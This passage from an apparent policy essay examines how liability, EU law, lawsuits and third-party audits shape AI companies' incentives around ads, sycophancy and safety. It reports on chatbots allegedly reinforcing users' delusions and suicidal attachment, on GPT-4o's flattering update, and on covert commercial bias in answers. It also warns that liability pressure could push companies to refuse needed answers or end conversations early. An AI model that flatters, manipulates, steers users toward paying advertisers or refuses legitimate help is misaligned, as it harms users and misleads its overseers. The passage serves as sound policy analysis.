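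The bill also discourages companies from finding out which users are minors. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights* explains that the original version applied to companies that know a particular user is under 18. OpenAI already loses ad revenue whenever its age prediction marks someone as a minor, and under the bill it would take on legal duties as well. A law that covered users whom a company should have recognised as minors would give it a reason to predict age carefully.

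In the European Union, the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue. An assistant that pushed payday loans on desperate people might fall under this ban. One that recommended slightly worse headphones would not, but EU consumer law separately forbids companies to hide that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. The newer duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine does not cover who pays the machine's maker. Qiu and Mei think it is unclear whether American or European advertising rules cover influence that builds up over many conversations.

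### Damages

Damages raise λ, the share of harm that a company bears in the profit formula. If one victim in five sues, half of those win, and the payment covers their whole loss, λ is 10%. In the earlier example of a borderline request, a subscription company with λ at 10% gained from refusing only if an answer would cause more than 32 cents of harm, and an ad-funded company only above 8 cents. If λ rises to 50%, the thresholds fall to 6.4 and 1.6 cents. The revenue model still affects when a company gains from refusing, but the gap between the thresholds shrinks from 24 cents to 4.8.

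The main test of liability so far has come from lawsuits by families of people who died. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases by August. A settlement costs the company money but produces no ruling, so other companies learn little about what they would owe.

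Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) notes that parents have also sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about suicide so that people would keep using it. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If a court accepted the parents' account, engagement targets could become evidence of fault. That would make them more expensive to pursue, but it would also give companies a reason not to write them down.

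These victims were users, but other lawsuits concern people who were not. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Like the Florida State University case, the lawsuit concerns whether a company owes anything to someone who was never its customer. A win for either family would do more than a win for a subscriber to close the gap in safety incentives left by paying customers.

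Lawsuits work much better for some harms than for others. A death is visible and serious enough for a lawyer to take the case. A traveller who pays $700 too much for a flight may never find out, and nobody sues over a quarrel that an assistant made slightly worse. People who were refused an answer they needed rarely sue either, so a higher λ could push companies to end difficult conversations too early, including some that would have helped the user had they continued.

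The revised EU directive may raise λ further. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it does not.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor could test part of answer independence by comparing randomly chosen accounts with and without ads, as described earlier. To detect an effect as small as a rise from 10% to 11% in how often ChatGPT names an advertiser's product, the auditor would need about 15,000 answers in each group. The effort is worthwhile because a one-point rise across 100 million shopping questions would mean a million extra recommendations.

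This comparison would miss any bias trained into the model, because the same model answers both groups. If OpenAI had trained it to encourage shopping, both groups would get the same biased answers. The auditor would have to see the rewards and data used in training to rule that out, and check whether they included ad clicks or sales. Comparing versions of the model from before and after ads launched would help, though they differ in many other ways.

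Qiu and Mei explain why auditors need more access to detect subtler forms of influence. Software can search answers for a brand name, but an answer that favours a whole category, such as supplements over more sleep, may name no brand. The auditor has to compare that answer with what the model would have written without the influence, and check for omissions, which common quality measures do not detect. If the assistant searches the web first, the bias may lie in how it ranked the pages, and outsiders normally cannot see the ranking scores. An agent that books travel may consult only one company's site, so that company's competitors never appear. Detecting slow changes in what users want would require following them for months, which conflicts with their privacy.

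Testing the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have revealed its flattery, but not why OpenAI released the update. An auditor examining that decision would need the A/B results for every candidate version, including data on return visits, along with the objections of the team responsible for tone and a record of who overruled them. If the company had written down beforehand which results would stop a release, the auditor could also check whether it followed its own rule.

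State attorneys general have asked for outside testing too. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to demand safeguards against sycophancy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025). They wanted independent groups to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

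The first auditors may come from an accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the accord self-regulatory. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to know what the auditors will examine. A review of internal controls could easily include launch decisions, since the auditor could check whether the company followed its own procedure. Answer independence is less obviously part of such a review, and auditors may well ignore it unless the standards mention commercial influence.

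Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, and under the accord the AI companies hire their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the factories routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.
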